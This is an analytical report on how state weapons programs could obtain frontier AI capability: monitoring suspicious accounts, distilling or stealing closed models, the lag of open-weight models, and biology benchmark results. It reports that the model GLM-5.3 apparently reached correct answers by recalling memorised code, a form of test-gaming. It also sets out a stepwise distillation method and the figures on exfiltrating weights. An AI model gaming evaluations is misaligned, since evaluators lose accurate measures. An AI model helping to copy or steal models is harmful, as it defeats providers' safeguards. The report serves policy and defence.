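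Watching also has drawbacks, as the Khan network showed. American and British intelligence followed the network for several years before the seizure of the ship in 2003, and Libya kept receiving enrichment equipment during that time. The agencies learned a great deal and eventually broke up the network, but they took a considerable risk. With an AI account, the risk depends mainly on the model. Watching carries little risk if the account provides only clerical help from an old model, as in the bird flu case, but a program that can get expert help with a difficult experiment could make real progress during a month of observation.

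This suggests a middle course, in which the provider keeps a suspicious account open but restricts it to a weaker model or tighter filters. Anthropic's filters did this to the bird flu researcher without anyone planning it, and the company ended up with weeks of detail about the research. But an attentive user will notice the refusals. The virologists' platform treated the refusals as a customer service problem and worked around them.

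Governments and providers also want different things. An intelligence agency that knows little about a weapons program will want the program's account left open, and agencies often know little about biological weapons programs, as the State Department's uncertainty about Iran shows. A provider has to consider its other customers, because if foreign companies came to believe that American providers leave accounts open to gather intelligence, many would leave, including those with nothing to hide. Weapons programs would leave too, which would deny them the best models but also end whatever the agencies were learning.

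Publishing cases has a similar trade-off. Anthropic's report helps other companies recognise the same behaviour and may deter officials who assumed that nobody was watching, but future users can also learn from it which mistakes exposed earlier ones.

For suspected biological, chemical or nuclear weapons work, the provider could sensibly restrict the account at once, tell the government, and close the account after a short fixed period unless the government gives a reason to wait. The government can better judge whether the intelligence from leaving the account open is worth the risk, since it can compare the account with its other sources, while the provider can better judge how much the model is helping. Neither can decide well alone, and a provider that closes the account before reporting it decides without the government's information.

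## Copying a closed model by distillation or theft

A company that has saved enough of a closed model's answers can use them for distillation, training another model to imitate it, even after the provider closes the company's account. Someone who steals the weights gets the model itself. The provider cannot monitor how either copy is used or cut off access to it.

### How distillation works

AI companies routinely distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. An outsider would go about it roughly like this:

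1. The copier starts with a student that can already read and write well, either its own model or a downloaded one.
2. It assembles a large set of tasks in the skill it wants, such as fixing faulty software.
3. It sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers, including any reasoning the teacher shows.
4. It throws out answers that are wrong or badly written.
5. It fine-tunes the student on the remaining answers until the student tends to produce similar ones.

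The copier can also train the student on the teacher's grades. The student attempts each task many times, the teacher grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the student's weights to make highly graded attempts more likely. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using Claude this way.

A company that distils its own model can train the student on the probability the teacher gives each possible next word. If the teacher is completing "Store the sample somewhere" and gives "cold" a 70% chance, "dry" 20% and "dark" 10%, the company can use all three figures. An outsider usually sees only the word the teacher outputs, and needs many more answers to learn the same probabilities.

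Even a very large campaign collects far less text than ordinary training uses. If a copier collects 30 million answers of 2,000 fragments each, it has 60 billion fragments, or 0.6% of the 10 trillion used to train the hypothetical 100-billion-weight model described earlier. Training that model on them once would take a thousand chips about ten hours at their rated speed, compared with ten weeks for the original training. The student therefore has to get most of its general knowledge elsewhere. It mainly learns ways of working from the teacher, such as how to break up a problem, use software tools and check a result, and it also picks up some of the teacher's mistakes.

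### What a copy knows about weapons

If the teacher model refuses a question, the copier gets a refusal, which it will probably discard. A fact found only in the teacher cannot reach the student model if it never appears in the teacher's answers.

But the student has usually read much of the same public literature as the teacher. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested a range of models and found that most had substantial knowledge of chemical hazards and inadequate safeguards. Such a model may lack the ability to reason well with that knowledge, which is what a distiller is trying to copy. Anthropic says its own experiments show that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology even when the copied answers contain little biology (*Threat intelligence report September 2026*, 2026). The company gave no figures, and it wants tougher action against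 distillation. Still, the claim is plausible, since the student can apply better reasoning to knowledge it already had.

Some sensitive detail may also get into the answers themselves. An OpenAI paper, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), notes that questions framed as general biology can draw out dangerous detail, so refusing only obviously harmful questions is not enough. OpenAI has trained its newer models to judge the answer they are about to give as well as the question. On 620 test questions related to biological risk, GPT-5 Thinking gave safer and more helpful answers than the older o3. Someone distilling a newer model should therefore get less of this detail, though probably still some.

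The student model learns the teacher's refusals only if the copier keeps examples of them in the training data. The copier can also train the student to refuse in other ways, but such refusals give little protection once the weights are public.

A weapons institute would have little reason to distil a model itself, because it can wait for a commercial lab to do so and publish the result. Several Chinese labs accused of distillation publish their models. The American provider would see the lab's coding questions but learn nothing about the institute.

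### The allegations against Alibaba and Moonshot

In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In an April memorandum, the White House described the distillation of American models as a national security concern, according to the Atlantic Council.

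Anthropic then accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators dated June 10. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* reports that the accusation covered 25,000 fake accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy office worker could match. Anthropic later said the campaign had peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 each, too many for any human user.

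Alibaba had not answered questions from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by June 25, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). It is confirmed that OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba, but OpenAI acted on suspicion.

The table gives the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to each lab. These figures are allegations based on Anthropic's own records.

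| Lab | Alleged in February 2026 | Alleged from June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 28.8 million (April 22 to June 5); over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| Z.ai | None | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
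| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Moonshot's exchanges allegedly included customer conversations that it passed through Claude, with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic thinks one of the customers was affiliated with the Chinese military. That customer was analysing camera footage of a single person with what they believed was Moonshot's own model, Kimi.

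In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3, its largest model, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of such campaigns. This is an intelligence assessment, and the agencies did not publish the evidence for it.

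The K3 claim is open to doubt. Anthropic's account of Moonshot, published within days of the advisory, says the forwarded requests went mostly to Opus models and does not mention Fable or K3. Fable was available to the public for only three days in June and then from July 1, and K3 was under scrutiny in Washington before the end of July, so Moonshot would have had about a month at most to collect Fable's answers and train on them. That might be enough for the last stage of training, but not for most of it.

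The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. This may only be a careless date range, but it makes the advisory harder to rely on for the details of who copied what.

A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, called the American accusations groundless, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

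### What Washington and the companies have done

On June 5 the White House issued a national security memorandum telling agencies to work with companies against malicious distillation. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property that could lead to sanctions. The October sanctions on five Chinese entities concerned Google's trade secrets rather than distillation.

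The companies have mostly lobbied rather than sued. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough for a lawsuit (Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026)).

Providers can also use technical measures against distillation. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful than the full reasoning for training a student model. The agencies advise companies to vary the answers they give suspected distillers or quietly move those users to weaker models, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). This could spoil a copier's training data without alerting it, but legitimate customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers and not know why.

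### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

The three agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese labs' strategy. Anthropic says only that the labs' advances depend on it "in significant part".

The best evidence that distillation plays a large role is the effort the labs allegedly put into it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A lab would be unlikely to do this for data of little value. Just Security also cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%, and a Brookings view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs get so close to American ones with so much less.

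There is also good evidence against copying, at least for DeepSeek's R1, the model that first drew worldwide attention to Chinese AI in January 2025. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, as Gibney (2025) reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper*. They conceded that the web pages used to train its base model might have included text written by AI. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said other labs' attempts to reproduce the method suggested that it worked well enough without copying. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted for DeepSeek in February are also far too few to account for a frontier model.

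Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, told Global Times that distillation is standard across the industry and that Anthropic's complaint reflects anxiety about losing its lead. Anthropic has since accused SenseTime of buying Claude transcripts for training. Some American companies partly agree with Tian. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection. Nvidia has an interest in the matter because it sells chips to developers of every kind, but the letter is right that distillation itself is common.

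The dispute is about what Chinese labs would have built without answers from American models. Comparing the same student model trained with and without the copied data could settle much of it. Anthropic says it has found large gains from distillation in its own research, but it has not published a comparison for any Chinese model. Distillation most likely saved the labs some months on coding, reasoning and tool use, while they did the basic training themselves. If so, stopping it would make the next generation of downloadable models somewhat weaker or later, but a weapons program would still have models to download.

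### What a thief would have to take

A thief needs the weights and three much smaller things: a description of how the weights fit together, the table used to split text into fragments, and software to run the model. Free software for running models is widely available, and an expert could work out some of the rest. The thief does not need the training data or the chips that trained the model.

Large models are a little harder to steal because their weights take longer to copy. At two bytes per weight, a model with two trillion weights takes up 4 terabytes. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about nine hours. If the company limits outgoing data to a hundredth of that speed, copying takes 37 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit need not affect customers much, because text answers are far smaller than the weights. Encryption offers only partial protection,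 because a server usually has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a popular model runs on many servers.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) identified 38 ways attackers could get at weights, from hacking to bribing staff. It proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
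|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

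A government intelligence service that is good at this work falls in the bottom two rows. RAND judges that reaching level 5 would take years and require help from national security agencies.

Under their 2025 standards, neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic promised to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends security in line with RAND's level 2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic adopted stricter protections in May 2025, with more than 100 controls, including limits on outgoing data. It designed them to stop most attackers, but not state-sponsored teams that target Anthropic specifically. Both companies may have strengthened their security since.

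A government too poor to train a frontier model might still be able to steal one. North Korea is poor, but the FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

### Confirmed thefts and leaks

No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights, but smaller cases have been confirmed. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in early 2023, and someone put the weights online within about a week. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in 2023 and read about its technology, but reportedly did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic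 espionage and stealing trade secrets about chips and supercomputers for the benefit of China.

The Llama and Mistral leaks became known because someone published the weights. A state that stole a model would keep the theft secret, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

The thief would still need a few dozen advanced chips just to hold a 4-terabyte model in memory, which is a large purchase for one institute but not for a government. The model would also become outdated, since getting updates would require another break-in. An intelligence service would have to keep the number of users small, because wide use might reveal the theft. That would suit a weapons institute, where a few cleared staff already work on a closed network.

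## How far downloadable models trail the best closed ones

A state program can download an open-weight model without using hackers or fake accounts, but the model will be months behind the best closed ones in ability. Engineers call this delay capability lag. Most estimates published in 2026 for open-weight models are between three and eight months.

### How CAISI turns test scores into months

CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published its estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. It used a method from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every student together, which makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams, even if one exam was harder. CAISI treats each model as a student and each test task as a question.

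The standard formula in its simplest form is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the chance that the model solves the task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and to 88% if ability is two units higher. Software then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the passes and failures of 35 models.

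CAISI gives equal weight to five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so a field with many tests does not dominate. It gives every model the same budget of text and the same basic tools. It then converts ability to a scale like chess ratings, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

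To get from points to months, CAISI plots scores against release dates and draws a straight trend line through the American models that beat every earlier American model. An example with invented numbers:

- The American line stands at 800 points in August and rises by 50 points a month, so it reaches 1,200 in April.
- A Chinese model released in April scores 850.
- The line passed 850 in September, so the lag is (1,200 − 850) / 50 = 7 months.

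CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro was 28 points either way, which would shift the estimated lag by about half a month. The estimate depends much more on how fast the American frontier advances. If the frontier rose by 100 points a month, the same 350-point gap would be a lag of only three and a half months.

### The results so far

CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of about two months.

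In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on June 16. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and on hacking tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed the same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking and does not estimate the gap in months. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The overall hacking score is rough because it comes from a single test with 41 tasks.

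The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a larger set of hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that test one skill and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks.

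The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, using a method similar to CAISI's. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months since January. Epoch's previous figure, from October 2025, was three months.

Newer estimates are no lower. In October Barry based the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on where GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model, placed on Epoch's index of hacking tests. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, gave a shorter interval. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models with abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview had arrived five months after Anthropic announced that model.

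| Estimate | Models | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
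| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* raised the possibility of a nine-month gap. This is a projection of what tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation might produce, not a measurement.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from the tasks, because open-weight models do relatively well on short questions with a clear answer and worse on long jobs in which an early mistake spoils everything after it. UK AISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 show this pattern within one study, although the institute considers the longer simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

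Developers can also train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, since the questions and often the answers are on the internet. GLM-5.2 solved 75% of a well-known public set of software problems, close to GPT-5.5's 81%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The security company Irregular found a similar problem when it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too, so private tests also help correct their scores.

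The measured lag also depends on what counts as the frontier. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch compares open-weight models with closed ones from any country. Both use release dates, so neither counts the time a company has a model working internally before releasing it. A lag of a few months can also correspond to a large gap in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2, with an index score of 51, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

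The measured lag also depends on the date, because it shrinks when a strong open-weight model comes out and grows until the next one. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Small differences in score can change the lag by months. In Epoch AI's table, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, with 153.5. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, so if Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, its lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The four-month difference between Epoch's and CAISI's estimates is therefore less of a contradiction than it looks.

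### The case against CAISI's method

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, object that three tests account for V4 Pro's low score. CAISI ran only part of the first, a set of hacking puzzles, and estimated the rest with its own formula. The second, PortBench, is private, so outsiders cannot check it. CAISI scored the third, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, differently from the official leaderboard.

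The published results support their arithmetic. On the other six tests, V4 Pro came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5. But both models scored 90% or more on four of those six, so those four cannot show which model is ahead. The contested tests leave room for higher scores. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results, while DeepSeek was publishing its own model's scores and had no obligation to do so.

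Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI and Epoch both test models with simple tools, although developers train their models to work with much better ones. Better tools would probably raise every model's score, but it is hard to say which scores would rise more. Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to the frontier than the tests suggest, while Lambert thinks they are further away.

They also dispute the widening gap on CAISI's May chart, because Epoch's index has shown a lag of roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, with no clear trend. The critics' argument is stronger. A gap between two straight lines widens whenever the upper one is steeper, and the Chinese line rests on few models. CAISI's next result was a shorter lag of about six months, and UK AISI found that the lag on hacking had narrowed. The lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October could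 be the start of a real widening, or it could reflect a different set of tests.

### How little the tests cover biology and chemistry

Two of CAISI's current tests, GPQA-Diamond and FrontierScience, include questions on biology, chemistry and physics. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and the part of FrontierScience that CAISI used has olympiad problems with short answers. CAISI's older results draw on broad knowledge exams that include some science.

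| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 91% | 90% | 96% | 91% | 93% |
| FrontierScience | 75% | 74% | 79% | 80% | 83% |

The open-weight models are close behind on these two tests, and the standard errors are two or three points, so it would be unwise to estimate a lag in months from this table. The tests may be too easy to separate the models, and neither measures whether a model can plan an experiment or work out why one failed. CAISI's separate test of sensitive biology questions measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is right.

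DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6%, according to a Center for a New American Security report that Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) summarises in Chinese. R1 dates from January 2025, so its score is weak evidence of how far downloadable models trail now.

The general lag may not hold in biology or chemistry. UK AISI says its hacking results cannot be used to infer other abilities. The lag could be shorter where most of the relevant knowledge is in published papers that every developer has used, and longer for work that takes many steps. CAISI tested the American models with their outside filters switched off, but customers who rent a closed model get it with the filters on. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. For those questions, the best closed model available to an ordinary customer may be less useful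 than a downloaded one.

### What it takes to run one

The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a personal computer has. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion work on any one fragment of text. In a compressed format with one byte per weight, it takes up 1.6 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips that CAISI used for its tests, holds 141 gigabytes, so:

- 1,600 / 141 ≈ 11.3, or at least 12 chips to hold the weights.
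- With room for the text that the model is working on, about 16 chips, or two standard servers.

Kimi K3, with more than two trillion weights, would need at least 15 chips to hold its weights and probably three servers. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, two servers' worth of chips would cost about half a million dollars, which a government could easily pay if it could get the chips. Compression doesn't seem to reduce ability much, since CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in the one-byte format and could still reproduce Z.ai's published scores.

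Speed is a much smaller problem than memory. V4 Pro needs about 10¹¹ operations per fragment, using the earlier rule of thumb of two operations per active weight. A single chip running at its rated speed would take about five minutes to read the 300 papers on sorghum, and the institute would own 16 chips. Real speeds are much lower, but two servers could probably support a few dozen scientists.

A smaller model avoids most of this expense. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which has 27 billion weights, fits on one good chip. It scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index in November, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

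CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 gives some idea of the staff needed to run a downloadable model. Its team downloaded the weights, loaded them onto rented cloud servers, applied the developer's recommended settings and checked the results against published scores to rule out mistakes. A few engineers with experience of large models could probably do the same and keep the system running, although public figures on staffing are hard to find. A secret program would want to own its servers, since a cloud company would know who was paying. It would then need people to maintain the hardware and to move papers and software onto a closed network.

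### Whether the supply will last

Downloadable models already released will stay available, and UK AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". The supply of new ones is less certain because it depends heavily on a few Chinese companies.

Chinese developers release weights partly for commercial reasons, but the country's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Alibaba has kept its large Qwen 4 model closed. Z.ai has reportedly delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips. In August it also held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen safety controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, but it then released them. Beijing's draft export catalogue could require licences for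 the largest models. Still, Moonshot has continued to publish weights, and open release has won Chinese developers foreign users they would otherwise struggle to reach.

Washington has discussed restricting Chinese models since Kimi K3 came out in July. A source at a leading Chinese lab told Nikkei Asia that American lawmakers might make it illegal to download and deploy them, according to Business Standard. Such a law would bind people and companies under American jurisdiction, and a weapons institute in another country would ignore it. The models might be harder to find if American websites had to remove them, but copies would remain elsewhere. The larger effect could be indirect, because many small American businesses use Chinese models for their low price, and a developer that lost those users would have one less reason to publish its weights.

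Other American proposals are about warning rather than prevention. The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 in about three weeks and published it nine days later. The White House's voluntary reviews of new models don't cover open-weight ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

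If releases of downloadable models stopped, a program could keep using the last one it had saved, with no loss of capability. That model would fall another month behind the best closed models every month, so a model that started six months behind would be eighteen months behind a year later, unless the state could improve it with its own chips and engineers.

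## Whether a model behind the frontier is good enough for weapons work

A weapons program only needs a model that is good enough for its own tasks, and a downloaded model half a year behind the frontier may already be that good.

### The threshold argument

Suppose that translating a technical manual reliably takes a score of 1,000 on some scale of ability, and the best closed model reaches that score in January. If open-weight models trail by six months, one of them will reach it in July, and an institute can then do the job on its own server. The best closed model may score 1,300 by then, but the translation will still take only 1,000.

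A model that is good enough for a task may not stay good enough if an opponent keeps making the task harder. Defenders of computer systems use new models to find and fix weaknesses, so a hacker with a six-month-old model may find only weaknesses that have already been fixed. Most laboratory work has no such opponent, since bacteria grow the same way whatever model a rival country is using. But a weapons program faces opponents when it buys equipment abroad, hides from foreign intelligence or tries to stay ahead of another country's vaccines.

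Putting dates on the argument requires a level of ability that matters and the month when the frontier reached it. One candidate is May 2025, when Anthropic added stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written soon afterwards, explains that the main worry was biological weapons. With a lag of four to eight months, open-weight models would have reached the same level between September 2025 and January 2026. UK AISI's figure of six to ten months, for hacking in most of 2025, would give November 2025 to March 2026, and both periods are now over.

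Two later statements by Anthropic concern stronger actors than undergraduates. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop such weapons. In June, Anthropic wrote in the system card it published with Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

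| Anthropic's statement about a closed model | Date | Four to eight months later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4: could not rule out significant help to people with basic technical training | May 2025 | September 2025 to January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6: could not rule out help to "moderately-resourced state programs" | February 2026 | June to October 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5: can significantly help well-resourced actors if it has no safeguards | June 2026 | October 2026 to February 2027 |

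The middle row matters most for a state. If the lag in biology is like the lag elsewhere, then since the summer or autumn of 2026 a government has been able to download a model with the abilities that worried Anthropic in Opus 4.6.

However, "could not rule out" reflects the limits of Anthropic's tests, and the model may have been less capable than the company feared. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's parliament in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Other companies' models may have reached the same level earlier. The essay on open weights gave perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3, released a month before Opus 4, could substantially help with such weapons.

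### Whom the developers' thresholds describe

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one concerns help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, concerns help for experts and the pursuit of novel weapons. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing models' refusals, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 falls between the two, and that OpenAI classifies GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level that mainly concerns novices.

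Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies as of April 2026. In the parts on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, Amazon described non-experts, Microsoft described people with doctorates, and Meta described groups "with extensive resources". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe any attackers. No policy named a government in those parts. Google DeepMind mentioned "well-resourced state actors", but only for cyberattacks. Zhang adds that DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose models a weapons program could download, have published very little about the attackers they consider.

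This affects what the companies test. A company worried about an undergraduate will test whether its model can walk a beginner through a procedure. For a state program, it is more useful to test whether the model can speed up work that the staff already know how to do.

Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced actors but had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true if the model speeds up known work without supplying ideas for something new. But a state program may not need anything new, since the anthrax that Iraq bought in the 1980s was a familiar pathogen. A model that has not crossed CB-2 could therefore still give real help to a program like Iraq's.

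Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the threshold for novel weapons in August, so the company's judgments before and after that may not use the same definition. In November, the company judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. If a closed model crossed CB-2 in March 2027, the threshold argument would put the first downloadable equivalent between July and November, giving governments four to eight months to prepare.

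### Biology and chemistry tests of open-weight models

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains the widest recent comparison. The American company tested its own open-weight model, Beam, and twelve others on questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio.

| Subject | Questions | Best open-weight score | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 200 | 59.3% | 33% |
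| Advanced biology problems | 96 | 47.9% | 14% |
| Virology laboratory methods | 107 | 56.4% | 21.1% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 100 | 61% | 31% |

The reference score for virology is what experts achieved, and for the other subjects it is a score that SecureBio says beats the typical expert. The experts' scores are low partly because of the marking. Except on the advanced problems, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer gets credit only if it includes every correct statement and no others. With five statements there are 31 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time.

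All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen questions, and the best five scored within one percentage point of each other. A test of 100 questions has a sampling error of about five points, so it cannot rank those five.

Reflection AI did not test any closed models, so its results do not measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. They also show that "better than experts" can be a low standard. DeepSeek-R1, which scored above the human average on the virology test, came out four months before Anthropic tightened its safeguards. Either that test does not measure the ability Anthropic was worried about, or an open-weight model had that ability first.

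The most direct comparison between open and closed models comes from OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Zhang reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's frontier closed model, on questions about hands-on biology and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. o3 was less than four months old at the time, so the result fits the short end of the lag estimates. However, this is a single test by one developer, and it measures answers to questions.

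*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on longer tasks that combine biology and programming, such as writing instructions for a laboratory robot. Biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience spent 175 hours on the same tasks. All eight models, including the open-weight Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, beat the median biologist on every task. In a separate check with a real robot, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions that worked in all three experiments, after it corrected errors that the robot's software reported.

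However, some of the biologists' mistakes were programming mistakes, and each biologist worked alone for at most five hours per task. A state laboratory would have a biologist and a programmer work together. The models were also weakest on the one task for which nobody had published a method, which suggests that they are better at applying known techniques than at inventing new ones.

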